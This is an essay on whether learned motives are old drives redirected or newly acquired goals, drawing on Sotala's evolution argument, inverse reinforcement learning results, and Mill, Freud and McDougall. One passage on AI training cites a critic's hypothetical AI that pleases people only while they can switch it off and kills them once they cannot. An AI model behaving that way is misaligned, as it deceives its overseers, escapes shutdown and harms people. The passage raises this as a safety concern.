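# Is there a real difference between redirecting an old drive and acquiring a new goal?

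## What is the difference between redirecting an old drive and gaining a new goal?

People and other animals learn to pursue things they did not pursue at first. Adults may care deeply about money, chess or a football club, none of which matter to a baby. Psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, researchers in artificial intelligence have described this change in two ways. In the first, the adult still wants what the infant wanted (food, comfort, company, the good opinion of others) and has learned to get it from something new. In the second, learning has produced a new want that does not depend on the old ones. The American psychologist Gordon Allport made the second description famous in the 1930s, opposing colleagues who traced every adult motive back to an infantile or biological one. Both descriptions can usually account for the same behavior, so the two camps may not actually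 disagree about anything.

A seven-year-old girl learns the piano because her parents are pleased when she plays. She practises while they are in the next room, slacks off when they go out, and chooses the pieces they like. Forty years later, both parents are dead. She lives alone, plays most evenings on a digital piano with headphones, and tells nobody about it.

Her childhood wish for approval is a *drive*, which is a standing source of motivation, like hunger, that an agent has before the learning in question. A drive need not be inborn. The girl's wish for approval may have grown out of her need as a baby for milk and warmth, which usually came with a smiling face. It still counts as a drive relative to the piano because she had it before the lessons began. We can ask the same question about the earlier change by treating the baby's needs as the drives.

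A *goal* is an outcome that the agent values and adjusts its behaviour to bring about. The woman adjusts her behaviour so that she can play. When a key sticks, she gets out a screwdriver, and when a neighbour's party drowns out the headphones, she plays the next morning instead. Someone who drums a scale on a table while waiting for a bus makes no such adjustments, so it would be odd to say she has the goal of drumming. The *candidate goal* is the later pursuit whose status is in dispute, which here is the woman's solitary playing.

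An agent's *representation* is its internal way of classifying situations, and its drives and goals operate on situations as it classifies them. The girl's wish for approval leads her to the keyboard only because she classes "practising while my mother is in the kitchen" as a chance to get approval. If she wrongly believes that her mother has gone out, the wish won't lead her to practise, even though her mother is ten feet away.

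These terms distinguish the two descriptions of the adult pianist, at least in theory. The first is *remapping*, in which an old drive stays the same but the situations that engage it change. Over the years she has come to class any good playing, whether or not anyone hears it, as an occasion for approval. She may still imagine her father saying "lovely" at the end of a piece, or the glow that used to follow praise may now follow a clean run through a hard passage. Either way, she wants what she wanted at seven, but she now gets it in more situations.

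The second description is *goal acquisition*, in which a person forms a source of motivation that no longer depends on an old drive. On this description, the sound of a well-shaped phrase began to matter to her at some point in her teens and kept mattering after the approval stopped. She would play just as much if she stopped caring what anyone, living, dead or imaginary, thought of her.

She might also have stopped playing for approval and now play because she likes getting better at difficult things, as she did at two with wooden blocks. This would still be remapping, because another old drive, the wish for mastery, would have replaced the wish for approval as her reason to play. So evidence that she has stopped caring about approval would not be enough to establish goal acquisition, and anyone who claims that "an old drive" lies behind her playing should name the drive.

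### Where a motive came from and what sustains it now

Much of the disagreement about cases like hers comes from confusing the question of how she came to play with the question of what keeps her playing now. Both sides can accept that the wish for approval got her started, since the example stipulates it. The two descriptions differ on what keeps her playing.

A motive can descend from a drive without depending on it, much as a stone arch can stand without the timber frame it was built on. Masons need the frame to build the arch, but once the keystone is in, they remove the frame and the stones hold each other up. The analogy doesn't show whether any motive is actually related to a drive in this way.

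An activity can also come to depend on a desire that had no part in starting it. Suppose a boy learns the piano because his school makes every pupil learn an instrument, and not to please anyone. At nineteen he discovers that people at parties gather round a pianist, and from then on he plays for the attention and would stop without it. Knowing why he started would not tell us why he plays now.

The usual mistake is to treat "she learned to play to win her parents' love" as if it meant "she is really still trying to win her parents' love". The opposite mistake is just as common, and perhaps more tempting to defenders of new goals. It is to conclude that she can't be seeking approval because her parents are dead and nobody is listening. The wish for approval can remain after the people who gave it are gone, just as people keep promises to the dead and blush when they are alone.

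The two questions also call for different evidence. Old diaries, a teacher's memories or a record of which behaviour earned praise would help answer the first. The second depends on how she would behave now if something about her present motives were different. Her history can only suggest which drive to look for when answering that second question.

Human motives have an evolutionary history as well as an individual one. Natural selection shaped the drives that children bring to their first piano lesson, so asking where a pianist's motive came from can mean asking what in her childhood produced it or what her ancestors gained from the drive behind it. The current form of the dispute began with the question about ancestors and moved towards the one about childhood, though participants didn't always note the change.

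### Sotala and his critics

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) defends a recent version of the old-drive view. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, and that the traits it favours change with the surroundings. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths survived better than pale ones, and when the pollution cleared, pale moths regained the advantage. Fitness, roughly the number of gene copies that reach the next generation, measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment. In humans, on his account, selection favoured a collection of desires, including desires for sex, for having children and for looking after children, each of them for its own sake. He therefore rejects the familiar claim that evolution built humans to spread their genes and that humans, having invented contraception, now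 do something else.

Sotala argues that those desires are still in place. Contraception seems like a break with the past only if we assume that the desire for sex alone determined how many children people had. Foragers limited their families by infanticide or neglect long before modern contraceptives, and he cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, for whom a child is a future worker, had larger families. People in different societies give each desire a different weight, but he sees no sign that the process that sets the weights has changed. The same account covers new activities. People play computer games to pass the time, enjoy a story, keep company or feel competent, and the first hunter-gatherers wanted all of those things. Sotala could presumably explain the pianist in the same way.

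The commenter gwern disputed the claim about children. Any man who wanted descendants could have hundreds through sperm banks, with less effort than many people put into video games, and almost no man does. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the environment in which humans evolved, so selection never favoured using them. But there were no computer games either, and he counts those as serving old desires. His two positions are consistent only if what matters is whether a new situation engages a drive. A game engages the wish to feel competent because it supplies graded difficulties and visible success, whereas donating sperm does not engage the wish to hold and raise a child. So an old drive does not extend to every new object that would serve its evolutionary function, and part of the explanation must be how the agent classifies the object.

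A different commenter questioned Sotala about what it means for a drive to persist. The commenter agrees that, to a first approximation, humans still have the drives that selection gave them, but argues that drives differ in how closely they fix behaviour. Blinking and breathing are at one extreme, where it is hard to say whether there is a goal or just a clock that makes the body breathe. Altruism, the fear of death and the desire for knowledge are at the other. These abstract drives barely specify how to satisfy them, so people have to reason about what to do, and their conclusions can change abruptly when the facts change.

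The critic uses the eradication of disease as an example of old drives being redirected. For nearly all of human history, nobody could help wipe out a disease, and people attributed sickness to the gods or found ways to live with it. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, large numbers of people took up the project, learned to mass-produce microscopic biological products, set up international bodies, and eradicated smallpox. An outside observer would think that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate disease, but the critic holds that they were acting on curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, which are all ancient.

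The critic's story plausibly explains why eradication campaigns exist, but it is less clear what it establishes about any one campaigner. Suppose a doctor joined the smallpox programme out of pity for the sick and worked on it for thirty years. By the end, she may want the virus gone in order to spare people pain. Or she may want it gone for its own sake, and feel cheated by the sample left in a laboratory freezer even after experts convince her that it threatens nobody. Ancient drives explain how she came to the work in both cases, so the explanation leaves her present motive open.

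Sotala replied that very different behaviour need not mean different values. If people of the distant past heard about sorcerers who destroyed a disease for ever, they might wonder why the sorcerers bothered to cure other tribes, but they would not find the motive alien. Sotala then distinguished deep values, which stay relatively constant, from the emotional responses, tastes and identities that people learn as strategies for fulfilling them. His example is a tribal warrior disgusted by modern office life. The warrior got love, respect and power by fighting, and he made that strategy part of his sense of what is beautiful and what is shameful. Sotala suggests that the warrior might find modern society less horrible if he saw that it offered other ways to get the same things.

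This is the most useful part of the exchange because Sotala addresses present support. If the warrior's disgust is a strategy in the service of love, respect and power, it should fade once he fully grasps that it no longer serves them. But most of Sotala's evidence, such as modern readers' ability to follow Homer and anthropologists' finding the same psychological universals everywhere, suggests that people share a stock of basic motives. It does not show that each person's particular attachments still draw on that stock. Sotala also hedges the prediction by calling learned responses "at least in principle updatable", within limits that temperament may set. Suppose the warrior has honour, affection and influence in his new life, knows it, and is still disgusted after twenty years. One could call his disgust a strategy that is slow to update, or a value he now holds for its own sake. Nothing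 in the two-level picture determines when the first description must give way to the second.

Neither Sotala nor the critic defends goal acquisition. Both accept that the drives are old, and they argue about how much behaviour can change while the drives stay the same.

They care about this because of what it suggests about trained AI systems. Developers reward a system for certain conduct in some situations, then use it in others and hope its motives carry over. Sotala accepts a weak lesson from evolution, that a motive operates regardless of what the process that produced it was supposed to achieve, so good conduct in training doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. He rejects the stronger lesson that we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart from the intended goal beyond recognition, because human desires have survived great changes of circumstance fairly intact, and he is cautious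 about the whole analogy. The critic thinks an AI could be dangerous even if its drives stayed intact. In the critic's example, an AI has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles and pleases people only while they can switch it off. When they no longer can, the same drive leads it to kill them. So8res (2022) similarly argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. A complete list of the drives that training gave a system would limit what it could come to want for its own sake only if the system could remap those drives but not acquire new goals.

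### What a well-defined distinction would need

Whether remapping and goal acquisition are different things depends on whether there is a rule for telling them apart. Given enough facts about the pianist, the rule must classify her motive as an old drive or a new goal. It may leave some cases undecided, as the rule for "adult" does with a seventeen-year-old who runs a business, but it must settle the ordinary ones. The rule can be well defined even if nobody can apply it today. For example, there may be a fact about whether she would go on playing if her wish for approval vanished, even though no one knows how to make it vanish.

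The verdict must also not depend on the describer's choice of words. Suppose one friend says that the pianist "loves music for its own sake" and another says that she "plays for a listener in her head". If both know the same facts about her but the rule gives a different answer for each, it is classifying their descriptions rather than her motives. A cup of tea has a different temperature reading in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, but the hotter of two cups is the same on both scales. The answer to "Old drive or new goal?" would have to stay the same across descriptions in the same way.

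Finally, the rule must be able to give either answer. "A motive is an old drive if an old drive had any part in producing it" is clear enough for two observers to apply alike. But it classifies every motive an agent learns through its drives as an old drive, which decides the question against new goals before anyone considers the pianist. "A goal is new if its object is new" has the opposite fault, because it would count a hungry traveller's first taste of an unfamiliar fruit as a new goal. Sotala's collection of basic desires has a milder form of the first problem. A motive can fall outside the collection only if the collection is fixed in advance, so that its defender can't add a desire whenever a difficult case comes up.

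Independence from wording looks like the hardest of these requirements to meet. A description of a motive has two adjustable parts, the drive and the representation it works on. A change in one can apparently always make up for a change in the other, so any supposed new goal can also be described as an old drive working on a changed representation.

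## Can every new goal be redescribed as an old drive?

Formally it can, with one condition, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write s for a situation, such as an evening at the piano with the headphones on. The agent's representation, f, sorts situations into inner classes, so f(s) is what the agent takes s to be. The drive, D, gives each class a number for how strongly it attracts the agent. The value of a situation to the agent is then

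U(s) = D(f(s)).

In the pianist's childhood, f classed practice within her mother's hearing as a good chance of approval, and D made that class attractive.

### The argument and its mirror image

Suppose that years later the agent has different values, U′. We can redescribe them as the old drive, D, only if there is a new representation, f′, such that U′(s) = D(f′(s)) for every situation s.

The old drive D can reproduce the new values U′ if every one of them lies in the range of D, the set of numbers that the drive can produce. For each situation s, there is then an inner class to which D gives exactly the value U′(s), and f′ can put s in that class. If even one value of U′ lies outside the range, no f′ works, because D never produces that number.

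The condition rules out some redescriptions. A thirst with only two levels, quenched and unquenched, cannot reproduce a ranking of three drinks. If approval can never be worth more than 10 to the pianist and playing alone is now worth 12, no relabelling can make approval account for that value. But multiplying all her values by the same positive number leaves her choices unchanged. So if D can produce any value from 0 to 10, we can scale the new values down to fit, unless something besides her choices fixes the scale.

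The recipe builds f′ from her new values, without considering what playing alone is like or what she believes about it. If she now values playing alone and gardening equally, the recipe can put them in one class, however little they have in common. It treats everything new about her values as a change in the representation, so the drive stays the same only because we chose to hold it fixed.

The same trick works in the other direction. Suppose the drive really did stay the same while the representation changed from f to f′. For each situation, let N(s) be the change in value, D(f′(s)) − D(f(s)). Then

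U′(s) = D(f(s)) + N(s).

This is the old drive working on the old representation, plus an extra amount, N. Anyone who prefers to speak of new goals can call N a new goal, or a new aversion where it is negative. The only remappings that can't be redescribed this way are those that move situations between classes the drive values equally, and they leave no change in values for either side to explain.

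A believer in new goals might want the difference to be more than a choice of description, and propose that a different drive, D′, took over while the representation stayed the same. If the girl's representation puts playing alone and watching television in a single class, "no approval to speak of", then any drive that works on it must value them equally. She can come to prefer one only if she also comes to tell them apart, so a new goal in this stricter sense may need a change of representation too.

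### The pianist in numbers

An example with invented figures shows what the two descriptions share and where they differ. The pianist can spend an evening playing for someone who will praise her, playing alone, or watching television. When she was a girl, these were worth 10, 1 and 1 to her. Playing alone is now worth 9, and the other two values haven't changed.

On the remapping account, playing alone used to register as 1 unit of approval and now registers as 9, and each unit still has a value of 1. On the acquisition account, it still registers as 1 unit, and a new goal, which we might call music for its own sake, adds a value of 8.

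Her choices are the same on both accounts, so watching her for years wouldn't favour either one. She plays for praise when she can, plays alone when she can't, and watches television when the piano is being repaired. Her choices about gambles are the same too. A coin toss between playing for praise and watching television has an average value of 5.5, so on both accounts she would rather be certain of an evening playing alone.

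*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) offers a parallel from machine learning. Its model predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for, using separate components for the agent's preferences and for its beliefs about which places are closed. A version without the belief component predicted destinations almost as well, because agents believed that at most five places were closed in any episode. But that version cannot predict what an agent would do if it came to believe that a particular place was closed. Accurate predictions of an agent's choices are therefore only weak evidence that the parts of a model match the parts of the agent.

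To separate the two accounts of the pianist, we also have to change something inside her. Suppose her wish for approval falls to a tenth of its strength, so that each unit of approval is worth 0.1. (Experimenters do something similar to hunger when they feed an animal until it is full.)

| | Playing for praise | Playing alone | Television |
|---|---|---|---|
| In childhood | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Now | 10 | 9 | 1 |
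| After the cut, on the remapping account | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After the cut, on the acquisition account | 1 | 8.1 | 0.1 |

On the remapping account, the values of all the options shrink together, and she still prefers to play for an audience. On the acquisition account, playing alone loses only the 0.9 that came from approval, and she now prefers to play alone. Her ranking of the first two options therefore differs between the accounts, and we could observe which ranking she has.

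If she chooses to play alone, a defender of remapping can still explain the choice by saying that the wish for approval fell to a tenth of its strength for praise and television but only to nine tenths for playing alone. Nine units at 0.9 each come to 8.1, exactly as on the acquisition account. Or the defender can keep the tenth throughout and say that the cut also disturbed her representation, so that playing alone now registers as 81 units of approval, about eight times as much as real praise. A defender of the new goal can adjust that account just as freely. If she had still preferred an audience, with playing alone at 0.9, the defender could say that the cut had weakened the new goal to a tenth as well, leaving 0.8 from music and 0.1 from approval.

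Such a redescription can be legitimate if it makes a testable prediction. Perhaps the cut dulled her wish to please living people but hardly touched her wish to please her dead father. In that case, his imagined approval should still motivate her in other activities. If she also prunes his roses because he would have liked to see them tidy, pruning them should keep about nine tenths of its value too. Anyone who accepts that consequence is making a claim about her that could turn out false. But if they make an exception for the piano alone after seeing what she chose, they have only restated the result in terms of approval.

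Redescription is therefore empty only when we can freely adjust the representation or the strength of the drive. Adjusting either one is enough to fit almost any result, so a test has to constrain both.

Even then, the test covers only the drive we cut. Playing alone would also stay at 8.1 if its extra 8 units came from her old wish for mastery.

### What behaviour reveals about motives

Computer scientists have met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They describe the agent's wants as a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations (or to actions taken in them), and its behaviour as a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible, and found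 a large set. It includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. They proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This rule excludes the zero reward, but the agent's actual reward function need not be the one that gives its policy the largest advantage.

More data of the same kind won't resolve this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can separate them. It adds that the ambiguity is often harmless, because every candidate may serve the purpose equally well. Either account of the pianist's motives will do for a neighbour who wants to know whether she will be at home on Tuesday,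 but a therapist who is about to help her care less about other people's opinions needs to know which account is right.

Some kinds of variation do help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose somewhat at random while favouring better options. They showed that one can recover the reward from such agents' behaviour under two different discount factors (rates at which later rewards count for less) or in sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes that the reward stays the same throughout, which the procedure doesn't test. Similarly, weakening the pianist's wish for approval is informative as long as her representation stays the same, but that procedure doesn't test its assumption either.

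Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns what the agent wants into behaviour and includes its biases and mistakes. Any reward function then fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and simply produce the behaviour we observed. This is similar to the recipe for f′, since in both cases one of the two factors contains all the information and the other can be anything.

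Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward probably won't single out a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some silly pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that does whatever the person does. Another combines a reward of 1 for each thing the person does with a planner that always takes the most rewarding action available. Once we have the person's policy, either pair takes only a few extra instructions. A realistic pair would have to specify people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Its program is probably much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture.

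They also found that reversing the sign of the reward, and reversing the planner to match, gives a pair that fits just as well and is about as short. So we can't tell from simplicity alone whether the pianist loves playing, or hates it and reliably chooses what she hates.

Nobody in the dispute about her goes that far. Both sides assume that she chooses what she values most, that approval is among her drives, and that her childhood values were 10, 1 and 1. Given those assumptions, it is reasonable to ask which account is simpler, but the assumptions did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the beliefs about wants and rationality that we need before we can infer preferences from behaviour, and they argue that people who agree in their judgements of one another must share some of these assumptions.

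The argument also applies to an intervention. We can count the strength of her wish for approval as part of the situation, and then what she does after the cut is just more policy to divide up. The cut distinguishes the two accounts only if we assume that it weakens the wish equally wherever the wish operates. I think that assumption is more a psychological claim than a norm. The father's roses could be evidence about it, but only if we also assume that the same wish lies behind both the roses and the piano.

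*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when such assumptions are wrong. Any method of this kind needs a model of how people's wants lead to their behavior, and no usable model will be entirely accurate. Most methods, for instance, assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, which experiments contradict. The pianist's 9 for playing alone comes from assuming that she plays because of what playing is worth to her. If she sits down at eight o'clock partly out of habit, the 9 is too high, and both accounts are explaining a value she doesn't have.

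### What could hold the representation still

A representation does other work besides feeding one drive, and that work limits what we may say about it.

People use their representations to predict what will happen. If playing alone registers as 9 units of approval, as playing for her mother once did, the pianist should expect approval when she plays alone. She might pause after the last chord, or feel let down by the silence. After forty years of silence, she should also have stopped expecting approval, just as she would stop expecting a shop to be open if it was always shut.

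We can make this more exact by assuming we know what she wants. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. As conditions vary, the agent switches treatments at the point where their expected values are equal. If we know how much the agent values each result, we can solve for its estimates of what the treatments do. Richens and Everitt generalized this into a theorem about agents that keep succeeding when the mechanisms around them change.

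Suppose we offer the pianist a choice between an evening playing alone and a gamble that gives her an evening playing for praise with probability p and an evening of television otherwise. She is indifferent when 10p + (1 − p) = 9, which makes p eight ninths, or about 89 per cent. If approval is all she wants, she must be treating an evening alone as 9 units of approval. We can compare that figure with the approval she expects. If she is sure that nobody can hear her and that nobody will ever ask, she doesn't expect that approval, and we were probably wrong to assume that approval is all she wants.

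The comparison has limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how well an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in new surroundings, assuming that a model of the world guides it. They derived bounds on what the agent will do, so even with that assumption, behaviour alone may leave a range of possibilities open. We would do better to look for her expectations in several places, such as her surprise, her disappointment and what she tells a friend.

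A defender of remapping will answer that the approval is imaginary: the player expects no praise from others and supplies it herself, in her father's voice. This hypothesis is reasonable if the voice has other effects on her. She might play less in a week when she is angry with him, or enjoy a piece less if she remembers that he couldn't stand it. But if the approval's only effect is that she plays, it is hard to see what the word adds. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* raises a similar worry about formal models of agents. In its example, Alice might value the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster even though that condition makes no difference to how the world behaves. The post recommends attaching rewards to states defined by their observable consequences, rather than to abstract labels in a model. By that standard, "9 units of approval" needs some consequence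 besides the choice it is supposed to explain.

Other drives also limit the representation. The pianist might also fear being judged, so that her hands shake in front of an audience. If her mind classes an empty room as an approving audience, the empty room should trigger that fear too, and her hands should shake at home.

The range condition also applies when there are two drives. Each inner class then has a pair of numbers, one for approval and one for fear, and to redescribe her new values we must find a class with the right pair for each situation. Suppose her new values at home are 9 for approval and 0 for fear, but every class with 9 for approval has at least 4 for fear. No class matches, so the redescription fails, even though 9 is within the range of approval and 0 is within the range of fear. Each further drive that uses the same classes makes a match harder to find. We could add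 a new class, "approval without judges", but we would have to specify how the old drives respond to it, since they had no response to it before. The claim that the drives have stayed the same then begins to look doubtful.

A third constraint is economy, which can favour either account, but only after the cut. Before the cut, each account changes one number. Remapping raises a 1 to a 9, and acquisition adds an 8. If she then chooses to play alone, remapping needs a special rate of 0.9 for that activity, while acquisition needs nothing more. If she still prefers an audience, acquisition needs the extra assumption that the new goal weakened too.

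One extra number is a small penalty, and Armstrong and Mindermann's work suggests caution about it. A description's length depends on the language it is written in, and the fixed difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Somebody could coin a word for "approval, at a tenth of its strength except when playing alone" and no longer need to state the exception separately. The penalty becomes serious as exceptions accumulate. If playing alone, chess problems and a private diary had all risen in value, and all fell to a tenth when the wish for approval did, one shared drive would explain the pattern. Explaining it with new goals would require three separate coincidences.

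The drive has to stay fixed along with the representation, so we have to measure its strength by something other than the disputed activity, such as how the pianist responds to compliments on her cooking. But there may be no single quantity in her to measure. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in a talk to philosophers, *Evidentialism about Reward*, asked what, if anything, in us corresponds to the reward function of reinforcement learning. Philosophers and psychologists have given rival answers.

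### If goals shape the representation

All of this treats the drive and the representation as separate, so that one can change without the other. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the two arise together. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. A thirsty person, for example, sees several objects as "cups" because she can drink from any of them.

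In their formal version, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same state if the goal ranks them equally. If six routes lead from your house to the park and you only want to get there, all six count as one state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into two states, the routes that pass the café and the routes that don't, even though the streets are the same.

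In the pianist's case, this seems to eliminate the distinction. When playing alone and television were both worth 1 to her, they belonged to the same state. Now that playing alone is worth 9 and television is worth 1, they belong to different states. Because each state is by definition a set of things she values equally, her representation and her goal have changed together, and there would be no fact about which of them "really" changed.

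Experiments support part of the picture, namely that goals affect how people and monkeys represent what is in front of them. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review a study in which monkeys looked at moving coloured dots and judged either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The dots were the same in both tasks, but activity in the prefrontal cortex depended on which task the monkey was doing. In another study, people in a scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Their brain responses depended more on how useful an object was for the current purpose than on what the object was.

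But two things can influence each other and still be distinct. A man's weight and the amount he walks affect each other, yet his doctor can measure each separately. In the monkey study, the experimenters could change the task while keeping the dots the same only because they could specify the two separately. Molinaro and Collins concede that a theory in which goals shape the learning of value, and learned values guide the choice of goals, becomes "somewhat circular". They suggest that the circle is real and might help to explain habits and addiction.

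Amir and colleagues also keep more of the separation than their summary suggests, so the constraint from prediction still applies. They define actions and observations before introducing any goal, and they assume that the agent has a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each observation. In their mathematics, that model stays fixed while goals vary. They also expect the brain to represent two hand movements towards the same button differently at the level of sensation and movement, even when both serve the same goal. So whether the pianist expects to hear "lovely" at the end of a piece is part of her model of her surroundings, while how she ranks a silent evening is part of her goal.

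The constraint from shared drives holds up less well. It assumes that approval and fear use the same inner classes, but in this framework each goal produces its own. An empty room could then count as an audience for approval and as an empty room for fear, so her steady hands would not be evidence either way. How much of a person's representation is shared among her drives is an empirical question. The monkeys' prefrontal activity suggests that some of the representation changes with the task, but some of it could still be common to all tasks.

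Amir and colleagues also suggest that musicians enjoy the intricate patterns linking their movements to the sounds, and that explaining this purely as maximising a reward may miss what makes the experience desirable. The old wish for mastery could explain the same enjoyment, so the example doesn't show that musicians acquire a new goal.

The framework of Amir and colleagues shows that "remapping" is ambiguous. If the pianist wrongly came to believe that a neighbour listened through the wall every evening, her model of her surroundings would change but her preferences would stay the same, and even this framework can express that kind of remapping. If she instead knows that nobody is listening, expects nothing to follow, and treats a clean run through a hard passage as she once treated praise, then on their definitions the change in how she groups her evenings is the same change as the one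 in what she prefers.

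## Has the claim that all motives are old drives ever been open to refutation?

Some versions of the claim have been open to refutation. Several times psychologists have drawn up a list of drives, traced every motive to it, and then found behaviour it couldn't explain. They usually responded by adding a drive or broadening an existing one, so the general claim survived. Whether this is legitimate depends on what else follows from the change.

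Karl Popper developed his standard for such cases partly by thinking about theories of motive. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. A follower of Freud could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something admirable. Alfred Adler traced people's conduct to feelings of inferiority, so his followers could say that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any human behaviour that would not fit both theories, and he regarded this as their weakness. He thought scientists should protect a theory with an extra assumption only if the assumption made the theory easier to refute.

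In 1970, Imre Lakatos asked whether the amended theory predicts anything new. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where to look for this planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both assumptions could be tested, and the second failed. An added assumption is empty when it predicts nothing except the result it was added to explain. A special exception for the piano, made after seeing what the pianist chose, would be empty in this way.

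### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to show that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He admitted that they also seem to want virtue, fame and money for their own sake. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it buys, but the association can grow so strong that they care more about having money than about using it. Their desire for it may keep growing even as their desires for the things it could buy fade.

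If the miser's love of money drew its force from those other desires, it should have shrunk along with them. Mill still denied that the miser wants anything besides happiness. He argued that money has become part of the miser's happiness, because having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that Mill's admissions about money and virtue were in "naked and glaring contradiction" with the claim that people desire only pleasure.

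Mill called his claim a question of fact and told readers to settle it by observing themselves and other people. But he also wrote that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. If they are, nobody could observe one without the other, so observation can't test the claim. Suppose a woman dreads visiting her dying uncle and goes anyway. Mill could say that the thought of staying away pained her more. If our only evidence for that pain is that she went, this answer just redescribes her visit without explaining it.

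Mill made a stronger case about habit. He expected readers to object that a person of settled virtue keeps his resolutions without thinking of pleasure, even when they bring him more pain than pleasure. Mill agreed, and wrote that the will grows out of desire but can later be governed by habit instead. This protects his theory from the objection, because a person who acts from habit no longer acts from desire and so falls outside the theory's scope. But Mill also claimed that the only way to give someone a virtuous will in the first place is to make virtue seem pleasant to him or its absence painful, and a teacher could try to disprove that claim.

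William McDougall, a British psychologist, thought that Mill's kind of theory had already failed. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he objected that people sometimes act while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure, and that most animals can't foresee pleasure but still pursue food and mates. In his view, the striving comes first, and pleasure and pain accompany it and may change its course. He used instincts, rather than pleasure and pain, to explain why an animal strives for one thing and not another.

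### Freud's drives and McDougall's instincts

Freud defined a drive in a way that allows for new objects. In a 1915 essay he distinguished a drive's source in the body, its aim, which is to end a state of excitation, and its object, the thing through which it reaches that aim. The object is the most changeable of the three, and Freud regarded objects as interchangeable, according to Kingston University's *Drive*, a guide to the concept in French psychoanalysis. So a person might satisfy the same sexual drive through a lover, a painting or a stamp collection. But Freud added that an object becomes attached to a drive because it is suited to satisfying that drive. This restriction would give the theory some content if we could tell which objects suit which drives without first seeing what people pursue.

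Freud was willing to revise his list of drives. He first opposed the sexual drive to an instinct of self-preservation, later recognised a separate aggressive drive, and ended with one drive that binds things together and another, the death drive, that destroys them. He made the last change partly because some people seemed to repeat painful experiences, which fitted badly with the idea that the mind seeks pleasure and avoids pain. So evidence did count against a particular list. But a drive to combine things and a drive to break them up can together explain almost any human conduct. In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, Freud (1922) wrote that "the most elastic hypothesis" about what pleasure and pain are would be the best. This is a sensible way to begin on an obscure subject, but Popper objected to this kind of elasticity.

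Popper's complaint that psychoanalysis cannot be refuted may have been too sweeping. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in the 1980s that Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual desire. If Freud was right, paranoia should become rarer where people no longer have to repress that desire, and researchers can test this by counting cases. But refuting Freud's theory of paranoia would not refute the claim that all motives are old drives.

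McDougall's instincts were more specific. He held that they are few, that everyone has them from birth, and that only they can set behaviour going. Experience can change what triggers an instinct and what a person does in response. This is remapping, but it also allows new skills to serve the old drive. As Allport (1937) complained in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, McDougall thereby attributed the same source of energy, the parental instinct, to a mother, a kindly old philanthropist and an enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac.

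The claim that the parental instinct drives the collector could be tested. McDougall paired each main instinct with an emotion, and the parental instinct with tenderness. So the collector should feel something like tenderness for his china dogs, and be angry on their behalf when a guest handles them roughly. If he happily sells them all when prices rise, the parental instinct looks like the wrong explanation. But McDougall's list also included an instinct of acquisition, so someone determined to defend the list could switch to that instinct after hearing about the sale.

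Other writers were less careful, and the lists of instincts grew. In *Are There Any Instincts?* (1919), Knight Dunlap argued that psychologists were grouping activities by the purpose each seemed to serve. He said the same activities could be grouped by other purposes, so the groups reflected the psychologist's interests rather than separate forces in the person. The sociologist Luther Bernard surveyed the literature for *Instinct* (1924) and found several thousand supposed instincts. Edwin Holt mocked the practice in 1931, writing that if a man twiddles his thumbs, it is the thumb-twiddling instinct, and if he doesn't, it is the thumb-not-twiddling instinct.

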